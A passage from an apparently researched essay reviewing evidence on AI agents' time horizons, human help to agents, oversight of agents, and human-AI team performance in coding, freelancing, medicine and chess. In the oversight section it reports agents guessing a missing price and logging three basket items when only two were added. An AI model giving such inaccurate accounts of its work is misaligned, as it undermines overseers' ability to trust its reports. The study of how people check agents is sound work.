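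These results come from an early 2025 model in a basic scaffold, working on two mature projects with very strict standards. METR saw the agent make decent but incomplete progress on the softer requirements, and thought these skills might improve as fast as the core coding skills while staying behind them. It expected much to depend on whether language models could judge and reward work that a program cannot mark. The philosophy task from November 2026 is relevant to this question, because a model that scores arguments worse than people do would be a poor judge of them in training.

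### Looking for causes in the horizon data

METR's explanation of its original results came close to the first premise, that long tasks fail at a few points. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) observed that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing together long sequences of actions than with the skills or knowledge needed for single steps. If that is right, a person who keeps the sequence on course could get a lot out of an agent that already knows how to do each step.

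The evidence for a constant risk of failure was mainly that agents almost always completed very short tasks and failed long ones. But long tasks may also contain harder steps. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* argues that METR's logistic curve is a convenient shape and does not describe how an agent's reasoning breaks down. On the paper's mathematical puzzles, the logistic curve and the constant-risk formula ranked the models in nearly the same order, though only the constant-risk formula includes an assumption about how failure happens.

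Fithian tried to separate a task's length from its difficulty. His paper with Drew Nguyen, published in October 2026, uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question from the same set of answers. In simplified form, the model is:

p = σ(α − β × θ)

θ = f(log t) + family effect + task effect

Here α is the agent's ability and θ is the task's difficulty for AI systems. The function f converts human time, t, into an expected difficulty. The other two terms let a group of similar tasks, or a single task, be harder or easier than its length suggests. METR's standard formula leaves out these two terms and uses a straight line for f.

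The time a task takes a person was a good guide to its difficulty overall. Difficulty barely changes between two and 30 minutes, however, so an agent is about as likely to fail at a five-minute task as at a 25-minute one, and the longer task saves a person more time if the agent succeeds. The statistical model also needs a term for repeated runs, because one agent's runs at the same task resemble each other more than ability and difficulty can explain.

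Both Fithian and METR, in its March 2026 check of modelling choices, found that predictions for unseen tasks improve when the model assumes the same slope β for all agents. With a common slope, the ratio between the 50 percent and 80 percent horizons is the same for every agent. If the ratio is four, an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours has a success rate below 80 percent on tasks longer than four hours, and an agent with a four-hour horizon does on tasks longer than one hour. As horizons grow, the range of task lengths on which agents are unreliable would then shift to longer tasks without becoming proportionally narrower. However, the data may be too thin to reveal real differences in slope.

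### Easy failures and sudden gains

The same METR check showed that agents occasionally fail tasks that take a person only a few minutes, and that these failures have little to do with task length. The standard curve puts success on such short tasks near 100 percent, so fitting it to these failures flattens it, and a flatter curve predicts more success on long tasks. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes and fitted the curve again, the 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while the 80 percent horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

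When an agent gets a task wrong that would take a person five minutes, the person will usually notice. The same mistake in the third hour of a long run is much harder to see because nobody is looking at that step alone. People make such mistakes too, and METR cites research estimating that they fail at trivial tasks 0.5% to 1% of the time.

The results also depended on the kind of task. Without the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to seven hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference comes from a handful of machine-learning tasks on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor, Opus 4.5. For instance, Opus 4.5 repaired scrambled embeddings in half of its runs and Opus 4.6 in all of them. On another task, success rose from none of the runs to all of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks. METR describes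 the machine-learning tasks as optimisation tasks, and says that Opus 4.6 seems to be particularly good at that type of work. In optimisation, an agent can usually measure whether its last change helped, feedback that the philosophy and evaluation-design tasks lacked. People may have less to add to such work with each new model.

Users would benefit from knowing in advance which tasks an agent will fail. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for features of METR's tasks that could predict this and found almost nothing. In the wider set of features its author preregistered, only one, whether a task needs nothing beyond known approaches, reached statistical significance, and it did so barely and on only one measure. The author still believes that agents are much better at some kinds of work than others, and suspects that METR's suite is too uniform to show it. That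 seems plausible, since the suite consists of software tasks that a program can grade, and OpenAI finds large differences between kinds of work in its own research records.

Reading transcripts is the direct way to find out why runs fail, but it is slow. METR's first two public data releases cover 41,629 and 24,008 runs, by Zhao's count, while the original study counted failure types in only 63 transcripts. In those transcripts, OpenAI's o1 most often failed by giving up too early. The August 2025 runs seem to show a related fault, though METR did not label them that way. The agent submitted work without adequate tests in 14 of 15 cases, and with a wrong or missing core function in 12. More thorough testing would probably have caught some of those errors, so poor judgment about when to stop and poor error recovery are hard to tell apart here. The 15 runs show little sign of one bad decision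 ruining otherwise sound work, which is the case where a brief remark from a person would help most.

### Human help that is already in the test

An agent working alone on a METR task still depends on people to choose the problem, define success, prepare the files and write a program to mark the result. METR acknowledges, in a list of differences between its tasks and real work that Witkin quotes, that automatic scoring tends to reduce "the need for sensible value judgments". Such tests can therefore show that an agent recovers poorly from errors or stops too early, but they rarely give it a chance to choose the wrong goal. They probably understate what people contribute by setting the direction of the work.

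METR also lists lax limits on resources. When computing is nearly free, an agent loses nothing by pursuing a hopeless approach until its budget runs out, because it would fail the task even if it stopped early. In a company that pays for the computing, a person who ends such a run after an hour saves money.

The tests also reward guessing over asking. When the instructions could mean two things, an agent working with a colleague may do best to ask, which takes the colleague a minute. In the test nobody can answer, so the agent has to pick one meaning and continue. An agent that knows exactly when to ask can therefore get the same score as one that never notices the ambiguity, though the first would be much more useful to work with.

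Published time horizons also don't show how agents fail. Two agents could each complete half of all eight-hour tasks but fail for different reasons. When the first fails, it has chosen the wrong data in the first hour and done everything afterwards correctly. The second fails through thirty small errors spread over the whole task. A person who checked the first agent's work after an hour could rescue it with one sentence, but rescuing the second would require reading everything it did. Both agents would have the same time horizon, and the only way to tell them apart is to let a person intervene in the runs and measure how many succeed.

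## Experiments that give the same agent human help

Between 2024 and 2026, several teams ran the same agent on the same tasks with and without help, and help usually raised success rates. But the helpers ranged from practising professionals to language models simulating users, and some already had the answer. Few of the teams measured how much time the help took, so most of the results don't show whether the higher success rate was worth that time.

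### Plans and guidance on 17-hour tasks

*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 20 programming tasks that would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours) on average. The agents had to build programs from scratch, add features, fix bugs or restructure existing code. An agent passes a task only if its code passes every test of the new functions and breaks nothing that worked before.

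The tasks came from a pool of 958 university assignments and 50 workflows based on real research and engineering. Feng and colleagues discarded the ones that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, could already do. This selection keeps the unaided pass rate low and leaves plenty of room for human help to raise it.

They then gave help to two agents, Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6. In one setting, the agent received a plan before it started, with the key steps but no code. In another, it could ask a person for guidance up to three times. The person explained the next steps and what would come after them, but refused requests for code. A further setting combined the two. For comparison, the agents also retried the tasks without human help, using the test results from their previous attempt.

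| Setting | Codex: pass rate | Codex: minutes per task | Claude Code: pass rate | Claude Code: minutes per task | Interventions per task (Codex / Claude Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 15.0% | 8.8 | 16.7% | 17.6 | none |
| Retries with test results | 40.0% | 26.7 | 55.0% | 43.8 | none |
| Plan | 41.7% | 10.7 | 58.3% | 15.4 | none during the run |
| Guidance on request | 45.0% | 25.9 | 58.3% | 39.6 | 2.7 / 2.4 |
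| Plan and guidance | 50.0% | 22.4 | 61.7% | 35.4 | 2.2 / 2.1 |

Human help roughly tripled the pass rate of both agents. A plan alone produced most of the gain, adding two minutes to Codex's average run and cutting two minutes from Claude Code's. Even with both kinds of help, from people who could advise but not write code, Codex failed half the tasks and Claude Code failed 38 percent.

Small differences in the table mean little. The percentages are consistent with 60 runs per setting, three for each task, so Codex did better with guidance than with a plan by two runs. Claude Code did equally well with either.

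### Direction and error recovery

The plan is a fairly pure case of direction, because the agent gets it before anything has gone wrong. When a stuck agent asks for guidance, the person's answer both helps it recover and directs what it does next.

Plans and guidance seem to have rescued mostly the same tasks, because their gains did not add up. Codex gained 27 points from the plan and 30 from guidance, so it would have reached about 72 percent with both if they had rescued different tasks, but it reached 50. Claude Code would have reached nearly 100 percent, but it reached 62. One likely reason for the overlap is that a bad initial choice of approach causes the later trouble, and a person can prevent it with a plan or correct it with a redirection. The partial scores fit this explanation. Working alone, Codex completed less than 30 percent of the new requirements in 42 percent of its runs,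 and Claude Code did so in 38 percent.

On these tasks, a good plan at the start helped much more than later guidance. The plan raised the unaided pass rate by 27 points for Codex and 42 for Claude Code. Adding guidance raised it by a further 8 and 3 points, respectively, which is the closest available measure of the effect of help with error recovery alone.

The design probably understates the value of rescue. The agent decided when to ask, so an agent that did not notice its mistake got no help with it. Codex also asked for help 2.7 times on average when the limit was three, so it probably often reached the limit. A person who watched the work and spoke up whenever something looked wrong might have helped more.

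Feng and colleagues also read 50 failed runs, mostly by Codex and Claude Code. Agents often responded to an error with a superficial change, reran the same command and got the same error, repeating this until they ran out of steps. They also rewrote sound code when the fault was in the computer's setup, and forgot constraints from earlier in the task. These failures to recover from errors provide evidence from early 2026 agents for the claim that long tasks fail at a few decision points, updating the older evidence from GPT-4 and o1. Feng and colleagues do not count how often each failure occurred.

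Without human help, an agent that saw its test results and tried again came within two points of its score with the plan for Codex, and within three for Claude Code. Most of what people contributed in this experiment was therefore also available from a report of which tests had failed. But people had written those tests, and preparing a task, including its requirements, a model solution and the tests, took about 40 hours. Few people who give an agent a job at work have a finished set of tests for it.

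### How cheap the help must be

Feng and colleagues do not say in their main text who wrote the plans and answered the agents, whether those helpers had seen the solution, or how long they spent. Each task came with a model solution written by a person, and a helper who had read it would have known which approach works, unlike someone starting a new project.

The expert times allow an estimate of how long a person could spend writing a plan and still save time. Suppose a person does by hand every task that the agent fails, at 1,000 minutes each. With a plan, Codex completes 27 more tasks in a hundred than it does alone, and Claude Code completes 42 more. Writing a plan then saves time if it takes less than about four and a half hours for Codex, or seven hours for Claude Code. Somebody who knows the project could probably write one much faster.

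If tests already exist, however, the plan saves time compared with retries only if it takes less than 17 minutes to write for Codex or 33 minutes for Claude Code. The plan and guidance together save time only if writing the plan and holding about two conversations takes less than 100 minutes for Codex or 67 for Claude Code. So human help on these tasks is clearly valuable when the agent has no other way to learn that it has failed, but may be barely worth the trouble when a program can detect the failure.

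Under METR's formula with a slope of 1, an agent that passes 17 percent of 17-hour tasks has a time horizon of about 3.3 hours on that kind of work, and an agent that passes 58 percent has one of about 23 hours. A plan made Claude Code as successful as an unaided agent with a horizon seven times as long, and retries with test results made it as successful as one with a horizon six times as long. These results don't justify multiplying a published horizon by seven, since Feng and colleagues chose the tasks because an agent struggled with them.

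### Expert feedback on freelance jobs

The helpers were real professionals in *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the freelance marketplace Upwork. It used 322 jobs that clients had posted and paid for, in fields from translation to engineering. Expert freelancers turned each job description into a list of 5 to 20 criteria and graded the agents' work against it. When an agent failed a job, it could get the grades and written comments for each criterion and try again.

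| Agent's model | Passed on first attempt | Passed after one round of feedback | Share of retried jobs rescued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 39.8% | 51.2% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19.9% | 32.3% | 18.0% |
| GPT-5 | 19.6% | 33.5% | 19.0% |

Feedback added 11 to 14 points for every model. The graders had no finished answer to copy from, but they had a checklist that defined success, which a real client often lacks. Yi and colleagues also acknowledge that they gave no agent a second attempt without feedback, and some of the gain may come from the second attempt itself. The Feng experiment suggests that this missing comparison matters, because retries without human help produced most of the gain that people added. But the retrying agents in that experiment saw their test results, which are much like the grades for each criterion that Yi's graders gave by hand.

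Yi and colleagues did not measure the experts' time, but it can be roughly estimated. Somebody has to grade each retry as well as the first attempt, and only about one retry in five succeeds, so each rescued job takes four to six extra rounds of grading. The instructions asked for criteria that a grader could verify in a minute or two. If a round takes 20 minutes, a rescued job takes an hour and a half to two hours of extra grading, on top of the first check of every job. The jobs were deliberately simple, and a freelancer could perhaps do some of them in that time.

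Yi and colleagues calculate that a costlier method with a higher success rate is worthwhile when the value of a finished job exceeds the difference in cost divided by the difference in success rate. With gains of 11 to 14 percentage points, a finished job must be worth about seven to nine times the average added cost of the feedback. They describe their cost figures as illustrative. The jobs were small, with fixed prices and single deliverables, so they are a poor guide to what feedback would add halfway through a week's work. The agents had few tools and no access to the web.

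### When the helper has information the agent lacks

A person may improve an agent's work by using good judgment or by telling it a fact missing from the instructions. Many experiments on collaboration mainly test the second kind of help.

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) compared agents that could talk to a user with agents that could not, on planning trips, writing the related-work section of a research paper, and analysing tables of data. In one version, a language model, GPT-4o, played the user and had hidden information about each task, such as the travel budget or the section's required subheadings. An agent working alone never got this information, so the comparison favoured the agents that could talk to the user.

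Even so, the teams did not clearly win. Those built on the best agent design produced better work when they finished, but they finished less often within the limit of 30 steps. If an unfinished task counts as zero, multiplying the completion rate by the average quality gives an overall score. These are the scores for agents that also ran on GPT-4o:

| Task | Alone: finished | Alone: quality | Alone: overall | With simulated user: finished | With simulated user: quality | With simulated user: overall |
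|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 87% | 0.59 | 0.52 | 74% | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Related work | 96% | 0.58 | 0.56 | 97% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Table analysis | 99% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 89% | 0.43 | 0.39 |

Human help improved the overall score on only one of the three tasks, or two when Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced GPT-4o. Shao and colleagues found that agents often failed to finish because they ignored the user's messages, or repeated or skipped actions. Talking to a person also uses up steps, and the agents of 2024 communicated poorly.

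Real people did better in a study by Shao and colleagues. The 99 participants, who had relevant expertise or a practical need, completed 150 sessions with a GPT-4o agent, 50 for each task. Every session produced a finished result, which the participants then compared with what an autonomous agent had made from their opening request. They preferred the joint result for 86 percent of travel plans, 74 percent of table analyses and 66 percent of related-work sections, with margins of error of 10 to 13 points.

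These win rates come from people judging work they had helped make, which reflected preferences they had never told the other agent. The ratings also compare only quality, not the time participants spent. Satisfaction with the process was lowest for related work, at 3.06 out of 5, because users had strong views on how to organise the papers and often had to direct the agent step by step, which took a lot of effort.

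*HAS-Bench* (2026) measures more cleanly how much an agent gains from more human input. GPT-4.1 passed 39 percent of coding tasks alone, 52 percent when it could exchange messages with a user, and 64 percent when the user gave it relevant information at a fixed point. The benchmark's designers chose that information in advance, so the 64 percent figure measures how useful the missing facts were but gives little evidence of whether a person would have known which facts to offer. The gains varied from task to task.

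Missing information can also help when it arrives partway through a task. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents during 165 web tasks, such as finding a product in a shop or editing a page. A language model wrote the interruptions, and the researchers checked each one by hand. In the version that added a requirement, the agent started with an incomplete request and received the rest when it was about 60 percent of the way through. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 22 tasks without the message and 91 with it. With the message, it completed 70 tasks that it had otherwise failed, and failed one that it had otherwise completed. Most of the agents' successes came within about ten actions of the message.

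The rise from 13 to 55 percent shows that a single late correction can make a failing run succeed, at least on tasks of a few dozen actions, which supports the claim that interventions can be brief. It does not measure the value of human judgment, because the tasks were designed so that nobody could reliably get the right answer without that message. Weaker models handled correction less well. Mistral Large 3 gained 27 tasks but lost five of the 14 it would have completed uninterrupted.

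### Who notices that help is needed

Helping on request takes little of a person's time, because they can do something else until the agent asks. *ProSoftArena* (2026) tested whether agents ask at the right time. On tasks in a code editor, it compared letting the agent ask for help with letting a person take over the controls at will. Takeovers raised the success rate of Qwen2.5-VL, a weak open model, from 7 to 67 percent on one set of tasks, and cut the average run from 45 steps to 13. Letting the agent ask helped little, mainly because the agents rarely asked.

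A takeover is a much larger contribution than a hint, since the person does part of the task. A run that ends after 13 steps may be short because a person did the hard part. *ProSoftArena* recorded how many seconds people spent operating the software, which is needed to tell whether they helped the agent or did the work for it. Most of the other experiments have no equivalent measure. *SWE-chat* (2026) found that in real coding sessions, agents stop to ask a clarifying question in 3 percent of turns, while users interrupt or push back in about half.

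The Codex and Claude Code agents in Feng's experiment asked for help two or three times per task, so newer agents may be better at asking for help. But those agents were told that help was available and faced no penalty for asking. An agent that asked as freely at work would take up too much of someone's time.

### What professionals do with an agent's work

Most of these experiments use tasks that researchers chose, but in *KOLAB*, Hayati, Setiani and colleagues (2026) asked 50 professionals from 40 occupations to bring problems from their own jobs. Each problem had to need at least an hour, professional knowledge and five or more connected steps. The participants worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude in two one-hour sessions each, and the researchers recorded 115 hours of screen video.

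Two annotators then labelled what the professionals did with the agents' contributions. Across 692 cases, the professionals adopted 66 percent of the contributions unchanged, modified 19 percent and rejected 15 percent. A music producer imported a generated Afrobeats track straight into a video project. An architect liked the overall layout of a floor plan Claude had drawn, but rebuilt the walls to fix the route through the lobby and storage area. A video producer abandoned a generated clip of a schoolyard because its sound was unusable.

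The professionals therefore overrode the agent about a third of the time, or two or three times per session. Legal professionals changed 41 percent of contributions, about twice the share in any other field, and adopted 57 percent. Professionals in the sciences and in computing adopted 79 percent. Lawyers may edit a draft because it is wrong or out of habit, and the labels don't distinguish between these reasons.

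KOLAB has no sessions in which an agent worked alone, so it cannot show how much the professionals improved the results. Neither can an earlier study by Wang and colleagues (2025), which, according to Hayati and colleagues, compared the workflows of people and agents working separately. KOLAB adds a test of whether a model could anticipate the person's decisions. If a model could, an agent might know when to ask for help, or fix the weak part of its work before handing it over.

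The models watched the recording from the professional's request until the agent delivered its result, then predicted whether the professional would adopt, change or reject it. Hayati and colleagues scored the predictions from 0 to 1 with an average that gives the three responses equal weight, so always predicting "adopt", the most common response, scores only 0.27. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.49, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.51 on about half of the cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro predicted adoption for 71 percent of the contributions that the professionals rejected. Showing the models more of the session did not consistently help.

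The models were no better at judging how well the collaboration had gone. Participants rated most of the work highly, and a program that always guessed the most common rating had a smaller average error than any model. So current models are poor substitutes for the person, since they cannot reliably predict which work a professional will reject or recognise a bad session afterwards. But both tests used screen recordings, and an agent with direct access to its own work and the professional's files might do better.

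Agents can often get past obstacles without human help. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), people and agents worked together to reproduce published computational results. The evaluators judged that a person had to step in for 10 of the 30 obstacles they recorded.

### How well people check an agent

A professional may adopt an agent's work because it is good or because they missed a mistake. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues studied this directly in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026). They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent operates a web browser while a person can edit its plan, take over or approve its actions.

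In the first study, 12 employees of a large technology company ran three small tasks at once. Working with the agent, they got one of nine completed attempts wrong when ordering a pizza, five of ten when collecting recipes, and ten of twelve when calculating how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and guessed it. Three of the participants noticed, but none of them got the right answer. One participant saw that the agent was not using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

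The pizza error shows why reading an agent's account of its work is a weak check. The agent logged that it had added three items to the basket, and the participant read this and believed it, but the basket held only two. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) proposes as a design principle that tools for supervising coding agents should show the actions an agent took rather than its description of them, and should let the user redirect the work from a chosen point in that record.

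In the second study, 12 employees judged answers, some right and some wrong, using three kinds of summary. They could also open the agent's full record. They caught 39 percent of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52 percent with a text that linked to evidence, and 65 percent with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. With that list, they also accepted every correct answer. Participants who missed an error often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The three kinds of summary covered different questions, so the comparison is rough.

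These checks took six and a half to nine minutes on average, including the time participants spent thinking aloud, on questions that a person might answer in about ten minutes. Under the model above, that is close to the point where checking saves no time. Participants also missed more than the 20 percent of errors assumed there. If every check missed 35 percent of errors, as with the best of the three summaries, all four stages of the eight-hour example would be sound in only 30 percent of accepted jobs, down from 48 percent. People checking work on their own projects would probably catch more errors, since the participants had not asked the questions themselves and had no special knowledge of the subjects.

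For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster than with the original display, by about two thirds of a standard deviation, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the wrong answer than with the original display, by a little under one standard deviation. With so few participants, the size of each effect is uncertain. Checking faster leaves people more time, but the accepted work is no sounder if they find no more errors, and people who are more confident are less likely to look again.

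## Teams compared with people alone and AI alone

People who miss some of an agent's errors may still be better off with the agent than without it, if it saves them enough time. To find out, researchers have to compare them with people who work without AI, as METR did in 2025 for programmers working on their own projects. On average, both the programmers and outside experts predicted the wrong direction for the result.

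### METR's 2025 trial

For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it, and the projects had 1.1 million lines of code. The programmers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do anyway, which took two hours on average. For each task, a simulated coin flip determined whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they were free not to use it. When they did use it, they mostly worked in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, running Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

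The programmers defined each task before the coin flip, so AI could not make them look more productive just by producing more code. They did write more code with AI, 47 percent more lines for each hour of work they had forecast.

Tasks took 19 percent longer when the programmers could use AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Before starting, the programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, while economists had predicted 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent. Afterwards, the programmers still believed that AI had cut their time by 20 percent. They had forecast fairly well which tasks would take long and which would be quick, so their misjudgment was limited to how AI affected their speed.

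The trial is compatible with the premise that people judge AI work well. The developers accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions, most said they made major changes to clean up the code they accepted, and the work they submitted was of similar quality with and without AI. But the trial is evidence against the premise that human help takes little time, at least with the tools of early 2025.

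Becker and colleagues labelled screen recordings of 74 tasks to see how programmers spent their time. With AI, they spent a smaller share of it writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reading the AI's output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up the output took 9 percent of their time, and waiting took 4 percent. If a two-hour task took 2 hours and 23 minutes with AI, those two activities account for about 19 minutes, most of the extra time.

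The slowdown was larger on tasks the programmers knew well. The knowledge that helps experts catch an agent's mistakes also makes them quick without the agent, so they gain the least from working with it even though they have the most to contribute. The contractors were much slower than METR's staff on METR's own code, so even a mediocre agent might have saved them time.

The sample was small, and Becker and colleagues warn against generalising to new projects, unfamiliar code or later models. They examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the programmers' excessive optimism, the AI's unreliability and its lack of information nobody had written down.

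### How a slowdown fits a one-hour horizon

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its one-hour horizon, would complete a third of two-hour tasks alone by METR's formula with a slope of 1, yet it slowed people down in this trial. METR suspected that the cause was the difference between passing automatic tests and being ready to use, so it used issues from this trial in its August 2025 test.

Repairing an average run from that test would have taken 42 minutes, against 78 for doing the work by hand, so the agent saves time only if the overhead is under 36 minutes. A 19 percent slowdown would require 51 minutes of overhead, which is a lot for one run. But the programmers in the trial rejected more than half of what the AI generated, so they probably made several attempts at many tasks. If they then gave up and wrote the code by hand, 15 wasted minutes would be enough to cause the same slowdown.

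A person who could predict when the agent would fail would never lose time by having access to it, because they would not use it on those tasks. The programmers used AI in about 84 percent of the recorded tasks where they could. They expected it to help, so they had little reason to avoid it.

### The 2026 follow-up

METR started a second trial in August 2025, after many programmers had switched to agents such as Claude Code and Codex. METR (2026) reports results from 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the programmers had taken part in the first trial.

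| Group | Effect of AI on time per task | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 programmers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 returning programmers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new programmers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

METR believes AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but calls its own data very weak evidence of the size of the speedup. More programmers than before refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they did not submit some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting work that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without.

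Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI saves no time on seven of them and cuts the other three to half an hour each, so it saves 22.5 percent of the time across all ten. If the programmer submits only the seven to a trial, even a perfectly run trial would show no time saved.

METR describes further problems. Some programmers were less likely to finish a task if the coin flip ruled out AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others worked on something else while an agent ran and could not say how long the task had taken. Some said the quality of their work differed depending on whether AI was allowed. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up.

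Selection affected the first trial too. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant writes that he did not submit tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI. He also left out large, open-ended new work because it was hard to describe as a neat task, although AI might have helped more with it. Becker and colleagues had also asked for tasks of no more than two hours. The first trial therefore provides little evidence about long projects, where the argument for assisted value is supposed to be strongest.

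### Teams against the better of the two

METR's trials compared the team with the person alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 and compared teams with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better. It used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If test scores have a standard deviation of ten points, a g of −0.23 means that the team scored 2.3 points lower.

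| Experiments | Team against the better of person and AI (g) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Person stronger alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI stronger alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

The teams beat people working alone by 0.64, but on average the person or the AI, whichever was stronger, would have done better still working alone. The gain on creative tasks is not clearly different from zero, because only about a tenth of the results came from such tasks, but it is clearly better than the loss on decisions.

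Vaccaro and colleagues explain the reversal with an experiment that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55 percent right, the AI got 73 percent, and people with the AI's advice got 69 percent. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI again got 73 percent, but people got 81 percent alone and 90 percent with advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust their own answer over the AI's.

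On the hotel reviews, people would have scored the same by following the AI on a random 78 percent of reviews and going with their own guess on the rest, so their choice of when to follow it seems to have added nothing. If people and the AI made their mistakes independently, someone who always knew which of them was right would have scored 88 percent. The same calculation for the birds gives 95 percent, and the teams came close to that.

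These results count against the second premise. People who are weaker than the AI at a task are usually bad at deciding when to overrule it, so their interventions do harm. Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no significant difference. The size of the average loss is less certain. Teams are compared with the better of two measured scores, the person's alone and the AI's alone. The better score is partly due to luck, so the standard is slightly too high when the two are close. According to *Confirmation bias* (2025), the average loss also disappears if only the studies from 2022 and 2023 are counted.

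### Newer evidence on generative AI

The older experiments mostly used AI systems that classify or predict. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a new analysis in *AutoAnalysis* of 420 papers on generative AI. Teams again beat people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, teams did 0.35 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, or 0.20 worse without the outliers. So older systems don't fully explain the loss, though peer-reviewed experiments test models well behind the newest ones.

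In the new data, teams beat people working alone by a wide margin when the AI alone was stronger than the person, but not when the person was stronger. Because the person is the better of the two in the second case, the new data do not clearly reproduce the 2024 analysis's gain of 0.46 over the better of the two. Teams in the new data did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments of that kind, too few to tell whether this helped. Vaccaro and colleagues treat these comparisons as exploratory because other features of the experiments could explain the differences.

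The new analysis was a long task that agents did under human supervision. Agents searched more than 15,000 records, judged which papers qualified and extracted the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage, which they call a sanity check. A second agent, running a model from a different company, rechecked the numbers from 30 papers and found no mistakes. With a sample of that size, up to about a tenth of the papers could still contain errors.

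### Doctors with and without AI

Some of the clearest comparisons come from medicine, because a prepared case can have a known answer and the AI can take the same test as the doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, half of them with a language model. The model helped them very little, although it scored far higher by itself. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians, the clinician and the AI assessed the case independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. *Digitally Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Traditional Chinese Medicine* compared decisions on only five cases.

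| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| Diagnosis with a synthesis, 70 clinicians | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| Traditional Chinese medicine, five cases (points) | 29.0 | 33.6 | 33.8 |
| Written explanations for intensive care (share rated 4 or higher) | 65% | 85% | 53% |

In the first three rows the AI alone has the highest score, but its lead over people with AI is large only in the first. In the second and third, the gap could be chance. The way people work with the AI may explain some of the difference, since the clinicians in the second trial had to commit to a view and then confront the disagreements. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* summarises an analysis of 52 health-care studies, which also found that teams did better when clinicians considered the AI's output alongside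 their own assessment than when one handed over to the other. Using an agent that works for hours and delivers a finished result is closer to a handover. The analysis found that teams beat both the person alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

The last row is a writing task from *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, in which physicians revised AI drafts of explanations for end-of-life care. Thirty health-care professionals rated the revised drafts as more medically valid than the physicians' own texts or the unrevised drafts. The study was done at one hospital and used invented scenarios. Its result fits the 2024 meta-analysis, in which human-AI teams did better at creating content than at making decisions.

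Using AI saved the physicians in the 2024 trial little time. They spent 519 seconds per case with the model and 565 without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The written cases also made the AI's task easier, because someone had already examined the patient, decided which facts mattered and written them down. In a long project, gathering and selecting the facts is part of the work.

### Human and engine teams in chess

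Chess has a longer record of people working with AI than any other field. In 1998 organisers in León, Spain, began holding events in which top players could consult a chess program, or engine. From 2005 to 2008 eight online "freestyle" tournaments allowed any combination of humans and computers. Players call a team of people and machines a centaur.

Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, two amateurs from New England, won the first PAL/CSS freestyle chess tournament, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Their ratings, 1685 and 1381, were ordinary for club players. In ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005), they describe working with three ordinary computers. They usually picked up to three candidate moves, from experience or because the engines agreed on them, and split the analysis between themselves. When one of them found something strong, they compared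 how different engines judged it. In the decisive game, they rejected the move that almost every engine preferred because another move forced their opponent to misplace his queen.

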